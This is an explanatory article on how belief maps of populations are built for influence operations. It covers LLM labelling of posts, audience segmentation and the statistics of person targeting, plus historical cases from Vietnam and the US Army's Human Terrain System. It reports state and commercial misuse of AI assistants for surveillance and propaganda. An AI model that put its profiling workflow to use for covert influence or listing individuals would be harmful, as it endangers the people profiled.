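# Automated mapping of population beliefs and values for influence operations

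## What a belief map is and how influence operations use one

A belief map is a structured record of what people or groups in a population believe, value and feel about particular issues or actors. The simplest form is a table with a row for each person or group and a column for each question, such as whether they trust the police or think a vaccine is safe. Pollsters, health ministries and advertisers have built such tables for decades, mostly from questionnaires. Armies and propagandists have built them too, often from interviews and field reports. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now fill in the table from ordinary speech and social media posts, which removes much of the labour that kept such maps small.

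An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to change what a chosen audience thinks or does. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires an intent to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence", usually with a hidden sponsor. An open vaccination campaign falls outside that definition, although the research behind it may look just like a propagandist's.

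Soldiers and marketers call that research target audience analysis. They study a group to find which message, messenger and channel would influence it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (2023) defines it as "the focused examination of targeted audiences to create desired effects". *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin and colleagues, 2024) identifies social marketing as the most similar civilian practice. Social marketing uses advertising methods to improve health, prevent injuries or protect the environment.

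Armies are particularly interested in belief maps because of counterinsurgency, meaning military and political action against an armed movement that depends on popular support. Andrew Mackay, who commanded British forces in the Afghan province of Helmand in the winter of 2007, called it "a battle for consent and support". Steve Tatham, a former head of Britain's psychological operations group, quotes him in *Using Target Audience Analysis to Aid Strategic Level Decisionmaking*, a 2015 monograph for the U.S. Army War College. If the two sides are fighting over people's consent, a record of who gives it has military value.

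### Beliefs, attitudes and values

A belief is something a person takes to be true. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *From beliefs to behavior*, treat it as a judgement of how likely it is that something has an attribute or leads to an outcome, for example that the police take bribes or that a vaccine causes infertility. An attitude is how much a person likes or dislikes something. The same belief can produce opposite attitudes. In Lee and Albarracín's example, two people both believe a flat is quiet, which counts against it for a buyer who wants nightlife and in its favour for someone renting it for a rest.

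A value is a general standard by which a person judges what matters. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory distinguishes ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. He points out that values hold across situations, whereas an attitude usually concerns one object. People also rank their values, and Schwartz (2022) argues that the trade-offs between competing values guide their attitudes and behavior. Someone writing a message can confirm or contest a person's beliefs, and can use the person's values to choose reasons that might persuade them. Two people with the same false belief about a vaccine may need different reasons to drop it.

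### How a language model labels a text

A large language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of writing to compute, for a given text, how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. To label a post, an operator gives the model the post, a question and usually a list of permitted answers, such as "trusts the police", "distrusts the police" and "unclear". The model then generates a probable answer based on its training. Older classifiers needed hundreds or thousands of hand-labelled examples for every new question, but a language model often needs none. It relies only on the wording of the post, so irony, dialect and fear of speaking openly can all produce a wrong label. The model will also give a confidence rating on request, but it generates this rating as text too, and nobody knows how often "85% confident" is right until somebody checks. In one surveillance project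 that Anthropic stopped in June 2026, the operator submitted about 25 posts at a time and asked for each poster's demographic group, location and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each.

### The chain from speech to message

The work begins with recording interviews, gathering open survey answers or copying public posts. Software could copy posts in bulk long before language models existed, but interviews mostly still need people who speak the language and can get a stranger to talk. Tatham ranks audience research in three tiers. The lowest is desk research from afar, often in the analyst's own language. The next is contact with the audience without a tested method, and the highest is systematic research inside the country, in the local language. Tatham worked for a company in this business and so had an interest in the ranking, but it is still a useful warning about maps built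 entirely from posts. Collectors can use the empty rows of a half-finished map to see whom they have not yet heard from.

The next step is extraction, which language models have changed the most. Turning a thousand pages of talk into comparable entries used to take large groups of trained readers, who first had to agree on what counted as, say, distrust. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

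Once the entries are in place, analysts group people. The easy way is by age, sex and education, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that researchers generally agree demographics alone are poor at finding groups whose members behave alike. A belief map allows grouping by what people think. NATO's doctrine illustrates the result with a chart that places groups from friendly to hostile on one axis and by their ability to affect the outcome on the other. Its example district includes tribes, police, church leaders, criminal gangs and the Red Cross. Computers have done the statistics of grouping for decades, but naming the groups sensibly still takes somebody who knows the place.

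The next step is to choose targets. In the NATO procedure, staff draw up a matrix of possible target audiences, and a commander approves and ranks them. The map supplies each group's size, its leaning and some idea of what might shift it. Targets can also be individuals. Anthropic found that an Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and picked 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

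After mapping a population's beliefs, a campaign writes and delivers its messages. The map shows which claim to address, which value to appeal to and which speaker the group trusts. The cost of writers and translators used to limit how many versions of a message a campaign could produce, but a language model can draft them in minutes. Delivery still requires radio time, social media accounts or people going door to door. In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke argues that the choice of audience and timing matters as much as the content. He proposes using AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) to find sources, filter what they collect and suggest when and where to release a message. Yayboke is an executive at FilterLabs.AI, and his essay argues for the idea but does not test it.

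In the last step, the operator measures the effect by building the map again and comparing it with the first. This once meant sending interviewers out for a second survey. A model can now relabel new posts every week with little work, but the comparison is easy to misread. The people posting this week may not be the people who posted last month, and an operator who floods a forum with fake accounts before mapping it will partly be measuring his own output. The second map then becomes the starting point for another round.

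### Targeting messages and targeting persons

In this field, "targeting" can mean choosing which people receive which message (message targeting) or choosing individuals to watch, recruit, pressure, detain or attack (person targeting). Military vocabulary does little to distinguish the two, since NATO's definition of a target includes buildings, organisations and audiences.

The records overlap as well. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, one quality that makes an audience segment useful for a public campaign is that the campaigner can tell who belongs to it. This is a reasonable requirement for sending people the right leaflet, but the resulting file may also contain information about each person that a security service would want.

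A hypothetical district of 10,000 people illustrates the difference. Researchers have collected speech from every resident, a model has labelled it, and analysts have sorted the residents by where they live. Suppose at first that every entry is correct.

| Group | People | Distrust the police (attitude) | Think the vaccine causes infertility (belief) | Favour the armed group (attitude) | Value most often put first | Most trusted speaker |
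|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market town | 3,500 | 700 | 350 | 20 | Achievement | Radio presenter |
| River villages | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 40 | Tradition | Midwives |
| Hill villages | 2,500 | 1,300 | 550 | 140 | Security | Elders |
| **District** | **10,000** | **3,000** | **2,500** | **200** | | |

A health ministry reads the vaccine column and finds that most people who fear the vaccine causes infertility live in the river villages and trust midwives. It briefs midwives to answer that fear and counts vaccinations before and after, all without needing anyone's name. Real campaigns have changed their approach because of similar evidence. Tatham describes a Caribbean campaign against HIV that urged men to use condoms. Research then showed that men saw condoms as an insult to their masculinity, while young women worried about pregnancy and disease, so the campaign addressed the women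 instead. He reports a significant fall in transmission but gives no figures.

A propagandist working for a neighbouring state reads the police column. The hill villages are the promising audience, and their residents care most about security, so he circulates stories of police abandoning hill families to bandits. Some of the stories are true. He signs them with the names of invented elders, and at the next round he checks whether the 1,300 has risen to 1,500.

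The army is fighting the armed group and can use the table in two ways. It can treat the hill villages much as the ministry treats the river villages, by withdrawing an abusive police unit, meeting the elders and seeing whether distrust falls. Or it can ask for the names of the 200 people counted in the armed group's column. This requires no new data, because the group totals are sums of individual records.

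Now let the labels be wrong some of the time. Say the model misses 10% of the people who hold a view and wrongly assigns the view to 10% of those who do not. These rates are invented; measured ones come later, with the experiments on social media posts. Of the 3,000 people who distrust the police, the model finds 2,700, and it adds 700 who do not. The map reads 34% where the truth is 30%. An analyst who has checked a sample by hand, and so knows the two error rates, can repair this:

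(0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30

The same errors do far more damage to the list of names. Of the 200 people who favour the armed group, the model finds 180. It also flags 10% of the other 9,800, which is 980 people, so about 84% of the 1,160 names on the list are wrong. The formula still recovers the correct total of 200, but it cannot identify which 980 names to remove. With error rates of 1%, the list would shrink to 296 names, and a third of them would still be wrong. This happens because supporters are rare in the population, as the people a security force looks for usually are. A claim about a population, such as "30% distrust the police", therefore needs a very different standard of proof from a claim about one person, such as "this man supports the insurgents", even though both may come from the same file.

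### Three questions for every case

The first question about any belief map is how accurate it is, which depends on whether its labels match what people say about themselves and whether the people in it resemble those missing from it. A map can fail earlier, by measuring the wrong thing. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give the example of tools that reduce emotion to one score from negative to positive. Even an accurate map does not guarantee understanding. Tatham writes that in Afghanistan, where the US Army's Human Terrain System sent social scientists out with combat units, the more data the coalition collected about the population, the less it seemed to understand. In his preferred method, current perceptions and attitudes are only one of 29 components.

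The second question is whether the map was used for research, to craft a message, to compile a list of people, or not at all. Evidence on this is often limited. Plans and sales brochures, like the papers of the Chinese company GoLaxy, are better evidence of ambition than of use. Anthropic can see an operation being built on its service but can't see what happens after it launches.

The third question is whether the operation changed anything. *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, separates effort, exposure and effect. It uses the word "estimating" because the data are too weak to measure effects. Effort is the easiest to count and the least informative. A French advertising agency used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real readers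 engaged with most of the content it identified. Anthropic rated the network at two on the Breakout Scale, a six-step scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Even a high rating would show only exposure, not whether anyone changed their mind. A change of mind may not change behaviour either. Lee and Albarracín conclude that correcting a belief rarely does so on its own, and that people also need a goal that makes the belief relevant, supportive social norms and an opportunity to act.

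Person targeting needs a different test because it does not depend on persuading the people in the file. In the Iranian case, the effect to look for is what happened to the holders of the 39 accounts.

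## Interviews and village scores in the Vietnam War

During the Vietnam War, American researchers and officers tried to map the loyalties of the rural population by hand. Researchers interviewed captured and defecting insurgents at length. Military advisers regularly filled in forms on more than 10,000 hamlets, and a computer turned their answers into grades. Planners used the grades to help choose where to bomb, so later scholars could measure how the grades affected the villagers.

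### RAND's interviews with the Viet Cong

North Vietnam supplied and reinforced the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents of South Vietnam. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation under contract to the US Defense Department, began an interview study of why the Viet Cong fought and how well their morale was holding up. Donnell, Pauker and Zasloff (1965) reported on the first 145 interviews in *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964*. By December 1968 RAND had conducted about 2,400 interviews, and the reports of them totalled about 62,000 pages.

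Most of the interviewees were prisoners and defectors. *Some Findings of the Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Study* (Gouré, Russo and Scott, 1966) describes 450 interviews from 1965, including about 150 with Viet Cong cadres (the movement's organisers and officers), 47 with refugees and 39 with North Vietnamese. Although the fighters came from 52 battalions and 72 smaller or separate units, the report warns readers not to treat the interviews as a statistical sample. Prisoners were talking to people on their captors' side, defectors had already chosen to leave, and committed fighters who were still at large could not be interviewed.

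RAND also had to make the transcripts comparable, which the previous section called extraction. *Two Analytical Aids for Use with the Rand Interviews* (Denton, 1967) describes a code system that turned certain answers into numbers for statistical analysis, and an index that grouped passages by topic. At the time, the file held over 1,000 interviews and 35,000 pages.

Leon Gouré, who led the work in Saigon from the end of 1964, read the interviews as evidence that military pressure was working. He said that the Viet Cong were losing villagers' sympathy because of heavy taxes, conscription and the growing danger of village life. Fighters feared aircraft more than any other weapon, and one captured platoon leader told the interviewers that nothing destroyed morale better than bombs. Gouré and his co-authors also reported "no widespread or deep-seated popular hatred" of the Americans or the South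 Vietnamese government over air and artillery attacks. They wrote that villagers who had been warned tended to blame the Viet Cong for drawing fire.

This reading led to two kinds of advice. The first was to increase air surveillance and air attacks on the Viet Cong, by day and by night. The second concerned propaganda, which Gouré and Thomson (1965) had already discussed that August in *Some Impressions of Viet Cong Vulnerabilities*. Leaflets and broadcasts could play on the fighters' fading belief in victory, the dead and wounded their units had abandoned, and the promises the movement had failed to keep. This was message targeting, because each theme came from interviewees' complaints.

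Konrad Kellen drew the opposite conclusion from the same archive. RAND had expected Gouré to teach him about Vietnam, but Kellen soon found him "extremely partisan" for the South, as he recalls in a recording played in *Saigon, 1965 with Malcolm Gladwell*. Kellen came to think that the Viet Cong were cohesive enough to keep fighting under bombardment and that the United States could not break their will. Other RAND analysts saw a political problem. In *Viet Cong Recruitment*, Donnell (1967) found that the movement preferred persuasion to force and was good at persuading people. He thought South Vietnam needed leaders who could defend the countryside and give peasants what they wanted.

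One set of transcripts could support all of this because a fighter can be exhausted, terrified of jets and convinced that he will die in the next battle, yet still be willing to fight it. Gouré's team collected a great deal of good evidence of fear and hardship, but this didn't show whether frightened men would stop fighting. The same report notes that the Viet Cong's forces had grown during the year through conscription and that their organisation was largely intact. Reasons for joining also mattered. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) cites a 1968 RAND comparison of volunteers with men the Viet Cong had forced to serve. Volunteers were significantly more likely to report economic hardship and grievances against the government, such as the killing or rape of a relative by its forces.

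Gouré's interpretation reached officials quickly. He circulated an informal report in Vietnam and Washington on 9 December 1965, before the year's interviewing had finished, and gave briefings in both places that month and in January. The team behind the 1964 interviews also briefed government offices, so officials had heard from more than one analyst. RAND's bibliography dates Kellen's study of Viet Cong cohesion to November 1969, the year American troop numbers peaked at over half a million. It is much less certain that Gouré changed any decision. The military build-up had begun months before his December briefings, and he may mainly have given its supporters a reason to feel confident.

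When RAND released the interviews in 1972, its reviewers removed details that could identify individual interviewees. In a foreword it added to the 1966 report in 1975, RAND acknowledged that its researchers had reached contrary views "with totally different implications for U.S. operations".

### Grading the hamlets

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, wanted a measure that covered the whole countryside. In 1967, the United States and South Vietnam started the Hamlet Evaluation System, which regularly graded each hamlet, a cluster of dwellings within a larger village, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure).

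American district advisers filled in the forms. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) describes them as army officers of the rank of major or above who lived with small staffs in the districts they rated. South Vietnam had 261 districts, and the typical one contained 36 hamlets. The paper compares the adviser to the sheriff of a small American county who has to work out which neighbourhoods are dangerous, although the adviser was a foreigner in the middle of a war.

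At first the advisers used their own judgement to give each hamlet a letter grade. Two studies in 1968 showed that these judgements did not always match actual conditions, and the government hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective scoring system. From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions, some monthly and others quarterly, with the help of South Vietnamese district and province heads. The questions covered security, politics and the economy, including whether a Viet Cong guerrilla squad was active in the village, whether the government collected taxes there, whether children could get to a primary school, and how many households owned a motor vehicle.

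A mainframe computer then combined the answers. The designers had sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels. For each submodel, the program started with the five grades equally likely and updated their probabilities after each answer using Bayes's rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. This calculation required figures for how often each answer would occur among hamlets of each grade.

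An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 98% of A hamlets would report no Viet Cong taxation, along with 95% of B hamlets, 80% of C, 50% of D and 20% of E. A hamlet reports none. With A worth five points and E worth one, its score on that single answer is:

(5 × 0.98 + 4 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.20) ÷ (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20) = 12.3 ÷ 3.43 ≈ 3.59

The program rounded this to 4, a B. It then merged the rounded submodel scores two or three at a time until one grade remained. When it merged two, it took their average and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 made a 4. Rounding could therefore decide the final letter grade, which was all planners saw. In an example from Dell and Querubin, a hamlet with submodel scores of 4.7 and 4.49 gets a B, while one with 4.7 and 4.5 gets an A.

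The probabilities in the program were also rough. For at least one submodel, the designers got them by surveying field officers, whom they told, "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely. The designers threw out those furthest from the average and used the mean of the rest.

Critics attacked the system during and after the war, mostly for making the American side look better than it was. David Donovan, who watched the data collection during his tour of duty, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers rushed the forms or left them to subordinates, and inflated the answers over time to show progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste and delegation were probably common, but doubt that the answers were steadily inflated, because scores tended to get worse during the years they studied. Advisers also collected no answers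 for hamlets under Viet Cong control, where the government knew least. These hamlets made up about 3% of the monthly records in Dell and Querubin's study.

How much these faults matter depends on how the data are used. If every adviser graded a little generously, the national total of secure hamlets would be too high, and that was the figure people wanted when they asked how the war was going. A comparison between two hamlets could still be valid, since both grades would be too high. Kocher and colleagues rely on this argument when they use the data, and it is reasonable if advisers were about equally generous.

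A more basic limit was that the forms recorded only what officers could find out about a place, and nobody can read a villager's loyalty directly from a tax record or a school. A quiet hamlet might support the government, or the Viet Cong might control it so firmly that they had no need to attack. From March 1970 a separate programme, the Pacification Attitudes and Analysis Survey, asked people what they thought. Each month Vietnamese interviewers visited six randomly chosen hamlets in every province and questioned 15 residents in each. With 44 provinces, full coverage would have meant nearly 4,000 people a month. The survey mapped beliefs themselves, but it sampled only a few hamlets, while the computer system graded thousands.

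### What the grades did to people

When planners allocated the week's preplanned bombing missions, they considered the grade along with enemy movements, the position of friendly troops and the goals of the military region. Over half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to up-to-the-minute intelligence, so a computer-generated letter grade could influence them.

It is normally very hard to tell what bombing does to a village, because air forces bomb places where the insurgents are already strong. A simple comparison would find more insurgents in bombed villages even if the bombs had no effect. Dell and Querubin got around this by using the program's rounding of scores into letter grades. They found the program's probability tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington, and the advisers' answers on tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. With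 these they recalculated the unrounded scores, which the computer had never printed. They then compared hamlets just below the line between two grades with hamlets just above it, which were nearly identical except for their grade.

The letter changed what happened to them. In the quarter after grading, hamlets just below a line had air or artillery strikes near populated areas in 5.4 percentage points more months than hamlets just above it, against an average of 28%. The approximate monthly chance of a strike differed by grade:

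| Line between grades | Just above the line | Just below the line | Share of the sample near this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| B and C | 25% | 30% | 46% |
| C and D | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| D and E | 55% | 75% | 3% |

At the highest cutoff between grades, a small difference in rounding roughly doubled a hamlet's risk. Two checks support attributing this to the letter grade. During a 1969 trial, when the computer produced scores that officials did not distribute, hamlets on either side of a cutoff suffered about equally. The grade also had no detectable immediate effect on where ground troops went.

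To get from the effect of the letter to the effect of bombing, the study in essence divides one difference by another. Between grading and the American withdrawal, the share of months with strikes was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a line than in those just above it. The estimates imply that the lower hamlets were also about 2.8 points less likely to be in the more secure of two groups. Dividing 2.8 by 4.4 gives 0.64, so going from no strikes to strikes every month would lower a hamlet's chance of being in the more secure group by about 64 points. The average hamlet had strikes in 26% of months, which lowered its chance by about 17 points.

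Average bombing, compared with none, also raised the probability of an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, where the overall rate was 38%. These squads consisted of local people, so the increase did not come only from outside units moving in. The probability that the movement's political branch was active rose by 25 points. On the government's side, the probability that local officials collected taxes fell by 25 points, and the probability of access to a primary school fell by 16.

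The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The margin of error on the guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points. The calculation also extrapolates from a small increase in strikes, 4.4 points, to the effect of a bombing campaign several times larger. It describes hamlets that planners bombed only because of a marginal grade. The effect could differ in hamlets they would have bombed anyway because they had good intelligence on a valuable target.

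Worse, the errors compounded. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, advisers recorded the decline, and the resulting lower score made more bombing likely. Anyone reading the scores in order would have seen what looked like a hamlet going over to the enemy, and might have thought the first strike was well chosen.

Kocher and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They recorded who controlled each hamlet in July 1969, whether there was bombing within two kilometres of it in September, and who controlled it in December. Among hamlets under full insurgent control in July, 74% of the bombed ones were still under full insurgent control in December, compared with 51% of the others. Among those under moderate insurgent control in July, 39% of the bombed hamlets had moved to contested or government control by December, compared with nearly half of the others.

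The insurgents' strongest hamlets attracted about ten times as much bombing as the government's, so the raw figures prove little. The earlier study therefore matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, and in a separate analysis used control in July and August to predict September's bombing. Dell and Querubin object to the second method. It assumes that, once September's control is held constant, the earlier control affected December's only through the bombing, and they think that unlikely. Their own design avoids the problem, because nobody in the field could have aimed for a score of 4.49 instead of 4.5. Their objection is good, but the two studies cover different periods and agree on the direction. Planners had not yet received the 1969 grades, so the earlier study shows that bombing backfired even when the grades did not guide it.

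Kocher and colleagues explain why bombing could backfire by distinguishing violence against individuals under suspicion from violence against a place. People who fear being singled out can stay safe by keeping away from the insurgents. Bombs fall on the whole hamlet, so keeping away gives no protection, and joining the guerrillas may even be safer. Civilians also had little chance to act on warnings, because leaflets dropped from high altitude could drift for kilometres and were so frequent and general that villagers could not tell whether their own village was on a list. The argument has limits, since Jason Lyall's study of Russian shelling in Chechnya found that insurgent attacks fell afterwards. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen rebels, who were more local and less centralised, may have been easier for their neighbours to influence.

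Given these findings, Gouré could have been right that bombs terrified the fighters he heard from and still wrong about what more bombing would achieve. His interviews recorded the feelings of prisoners and defectors, whom the Viet Cong had already lost, so they could not show whether villages joined the enemy after a raid. The data on guerrilla squads are a measure of whom the Viet Cong gained. However, his evidence comes from 1965 and the strongest estimates from the early 1970s, so neither directly tests the other.

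Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between military regions. The US Army commanded one side and relied on heavy firepower, while the Marines on the other side placed small units in villages and built schools and clinics. Hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and in the attitude survey their residents viewed both the Americans and the South Vietnamese government more favorably. Other differences between the two services may explain part of the gap, but the comparison suggests that what forces did in a doubtful village mattered at least as much as how accurately the village was graded.

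### Simulmatics and Project Camelot

Like RAND, the Simulmatics Corporation, an American company known for a computer simulation of voters in the 1960 presidential election, interviewed defectors in Vietnam. Pentagon officials grew dissatisfied with the quality of its research and ended its contracts, and the company went bankrupt in 1970.

Project Camelot ended before its research had properly begun. The US Army planned it in 1964 to study the causes of insurgency and revolution in developing countries, aiming to predict and influence political change. It was to last three or four years and cost about $6 million. In December 1964, the Special Operations Research Office at American University in Washington sent scholars a description of the project, which Horowitz (1967) reprints in *The Rise and Fall of Project Camelot*. The office hoped to bring some of them to a four-week conference the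 following August.

Academics in Chile learned that the Army was paying for Project Camelot's research, and a public row followed. The State Department and the Pentagon fought over who should control American research abroad, and McNamara cancelled the project in July 1965. The row also hurt researchers who had nothing to do with Camelot. Diuguid (1966) interviewed sociologists in Santiago the next spring for *A Year After Camelot*, and one told him that they had always welcomed trained Americans but were now "very careful".

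## The US Army's Human Terrain System

Forty years after Project Camelot, the US Army again hired social scientists to study foreign populations, this time sending them out with combat brigades. Its Human Terrain System had teams in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2007 and 2014. *Mapping Afghanistan's Human Terrain* (Case, 2010), an Army news story, describes human terrain as a population's "beliefs, values and many-layered social interactions". The teams were supposed to learn about these by going to villages and asking people, whereas American advisers in Vietnam had mostly graded villages by filling in forms.

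### From a laptop to a team

In 2004 the Army knew very little about the people planting roadside bombs in Iraq. When a unit finished its tour, what it had learned about local families and tribes left with it. Newsweek (2013) describes how Hriar Cabayan, an official for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recruited the anthropologist Montgomery McFate to help build a database that soldiers could carry on a laptop. Andrea Jackson, a contractor, also worked on it. In 2005 McFate and Jackson published a proposal in *Military Review* for an organisation to meet the Defense Department's need for cultural knowledge.

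Colonel Steve Fondacaro tested the database in Iraq that autumn, and it failed. In *Reflections on the Human Terrain System During the First 4 Years*, McFate and Fondacaro (2011) recall that brigade staffs already had more gadgets than they could learn to use, so this one would have become "an expensive footrest". Soldiers also lacked the background to check the information in the database. The Iraqi researchers who supplied it had not reported their findings accurately, according to *The Human Terrain System* (Sims, 2015), a monograph based on more than 20 interviews with the programme's staff and critics. Fondacaro concluded that brigades needed researchers on their own staff.

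In June 2006 the Pentagon's organisation for defeating roadside bombs approved $20.4 million for a two-year trial of five teams. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command ran the trial, with Fondacaro as manager and McFate as senior social scientist. The first team, of five people, joined a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division in Khost, eastern Afghanistan, on 7 February 2007.

The trial was never completed. Within months, US Central Command, which directed both wars, wanted 26 teams, five of them in Baghdad by August. McFate and Fondacaro call this a "catastrophic success" and say they could not refuse it or slow it down. By 2010 the programme had about 30 teams, more than 530 staff and a budget of $150 million a year.

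The last team left Iraq in 2011. The programme ended on 30 September 2014, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, and the Army later told reporters that it no longer had a requirement for the teams. Hardly anyone noticed until June 2015, when Roberto González, an anthropologist and longtime critic of the programme, got the Army to confirm the closure for *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* in CounterPunch.

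González puts the cost at more than $725 million. *Academics in Foxholes* (Sims, 2016) gives nearly $750 million, and *The Quiet Demise of the Army's Plan to Understand Afghanistan and Iraq* (Gezari, 2015) gives more than $700 million. *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (Price, 2017) gives the highest figure, "as much as $800 million". None of them itemises the total. Some of the figures are minimums and others are maximums, so a true cost of $740 million would fit all four. The money came from several budgets, and the total may depend on which ones a writer includes. More than 1,000 people deployed, so the cost was up to $750,000 for each of them, including training, headquarters and contractors' fees.

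### What a team did

Each team was supposed to have a leader, a cultural analyst, a regional specialist, a research manager and a "human terrain analyst". The cultural analyst was to be an anthropologist or sociologist who spoke the local language fluently. The regional specialist needed similar skills, and both needed at least a master's degree. The other three were to be reservists or former soldiers. In practice, teams had five to nine people, and González says that very few of the academics spoke Arabic, Pashto or Dari. They relied on interpreters hired by other commands. A research centre in the United States answered questions from the field, and contractors ran surveys in places the teams could not reach.

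A team would read existing material on an area, write a research plan, interview residents and report to the brigade, a formation of about 3,000 soldiers. Marcus Griffin, an anthropologist who served in the programme, listed its products as community profiles, accounts of local leaders and how they got on with one another, advice on aid projects, guidance for soldiers on collecting the same information, and answers to questions from the staff. In Baghdad, teams also sat in on meetings of neighbourhood councils and sheikhs. Sims relays a claim by Pierce and Kerr, two members of one Baghdad team, that their team originated 80% of its brigade's reports on dealings with civilians. *The Human Terrain System in Northeast Baghdad* (Pierce and Kerr, 2012) describes the team's work.

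The main readers were the brigade commander and his staff. Few outsiders saw the reports, since the Army restricted almost all of them to official use and classified many as secret.

The best-documented successes had little to do with measuring attitudes. One team member traced a network of irrigation workers on whom a district's economy depended, and persuaded the unit to stop interfering with the water. Another found that the Army's purchases for a base had raised local prices so much that residents thought the soldiers were trying to starve them. *The Truth About Human Terrain Teams* (Davies 2013) describes both cases, which come from a National Defense University study that Davies co-wrote. An opinion survey might have recorded that these people resented the Americans, but it probably would not have shown that the brigade should buy its gravel elsewhere.

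Much of the work was more routine. Commanders often sent teams to compile basic village profiles, which one of them compared to "using a squirt gun to fight a forest fire". Ordinary patrols could have gathered much of this information, leaving the social scientists to interpret it. Davies reports that this arrangement worked when units in Afghanistan tried it.

The programme also had software, the Mapping the Human Terrain Toolkit (MAP-HT), for storing, searching and analysing what the teams learned. This was the part most like a belief map, since newly arrived brigades were meant to query it. McFate and Fondacaro say that they turned a non-working prototype into an accredited system in use in both countries. Price judges it a failure. It was cumbersome, and it did not connect to the Army's main intelligence system or to Palantir, the commercial package the Marines used. Both accounts can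 be true, because software can pass its official tests and still be awkward to use. Any continuity between brigades came mainly from team members who stayed on when a unit left.

### What the evaluations measured

Colonel Martin Schweitzer, whose brigade had the first team, said in October 2007 that it had cut his need for combat operations by 60%, which is the programme's most famous figure. The team had helped to settle tribal feuds, so he had some reason to credit it. But fighting can also fall because winter comes or the enemy moves elsewhere, and one commander's estimate cannot separate these causes from the team's effect.

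Four larger studies followed. In 2008 the Training and Doctrine Command asked West Point to review the programme. Faculty and students travelled to the programme's base in Kansas and then to Iraq, and interviewed commanders who had teams and, for comparison, some who did not. In 2009 the House Armed Services Committee ordered an independent assessment, citing "anecdotal evidence" of the programme's benefits (*HASC Assessment Of The Human Terrain System*, Small Wars Journal, 2009). The Center for Naval Analyses carried it out with minimal cooperation from the Army command in charge. The Institute for Defense Analyses interviewed 19 commanders for its 2011–12 study. The National Defense University's team, which received no cooperation from the command, interviewed nine commanders and combined those interviews with the institute's 19 for its 2013 book.

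All four studies found that most commanders valued their teams. This is evidence that busy staffs found the advice useful, but it is weakened by the overlap between the last two studies and by the small samples. Commanders also had reason to judge the teams favourably, since Defense Secretary Robert Gates and General David Petraeus both backed the programme. Sims notes this political pressure and adds that commanders tended to be less critical than team members. González, drawing on reporting by *USA Today*, says Army investigators found that many brigade commanders considered the teams ineffective. Davies had already complained that the newspaper's evidence of commanders' disdain came from only one brigade commander.

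The four studies relied on the opinions of the program's users. As far as Sims's and Davies's descriptions of the methods show, none of the studies compared villages that a team had studied with similar villages that it had not, to see whether fewer civilians died or more people trusted the government. Dell and Querubin could make that kind of comparison for Vietnamese hamlets because of an accident of rounding, but the Human Terrain System left no similar accident to use. Sims doubts that anyone will ever be able to measure the program's effect in numbers.

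### Recruitment and training

Ryan Evans, who served as a team social scientist in Helmand in 2010 and 2011, got the job after two ten-minute telephone interviews. As far as he knows, nobody checked his references. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of the Human Terrain System* (2015), he describes colleagues who exaggerated their experience, one who wanted to bring Christianity to Afghanistan and another who hoped to find funding for a doll factory there. Clifton Green writes in *Joint Force Quarterly* that the programme hired many recruits without interviewing them, and that high salaries attracted "absolutely unqualified personnel" as well as very good ones.

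The training lasted five and a half months, and Evans thinks perhaps two weeks of it were useful. Trainees learned too little of the language and usually found out where they were going only a couple of weeks before they left, too late to study the district. Until at least late 2010 they had no practical weapons training, and Evans paid for his own. Three team members, Michael Bhatia, Nicole Suveges and Paula Loyd, died as a result of attacks between May 2008 and January 2009. After reports of racism, sexual harassment and padded pay claims, an Army investigation found severe problems in the programme.

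The contractor, BAE Systems, did the hiring, but Evans blames the Army for writing a bad contract. Sims goes further and says that hardly anyone met the Army's requirements. Filling 26 teams as designed would have taken 52 academics who spoke fluent Pashto, Dari or Arabic, had field experience and were willing to live in a war zone, plus replacements for all of them when their tours ended.

Gezari reports that the staff also disagreed about whether teams should gather intelligence, advise commanders on tribal conflicts, hand out protein bars and peppermints, or do all three.

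### The anthropologists' objections

On 31 October 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) announced its disapproval of the programme. The board relied mainly on public information and did not wait for a systematic study. It based its argument on the association's code of ethics, which obliges anthropologists to say who they are, obtain voluntary informed consent and do no harm to the people they study.

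The board argued that people in a war zone cannot easily refuse to talk to someone who works for an occupying army, so a researcher cannot assume their consent is voluntary. Ed Liebow, the association's executive director, later made the same point to Inside Higher Ed: "You are surrounded by armed combatants." Evans carried a pistol on most missions.

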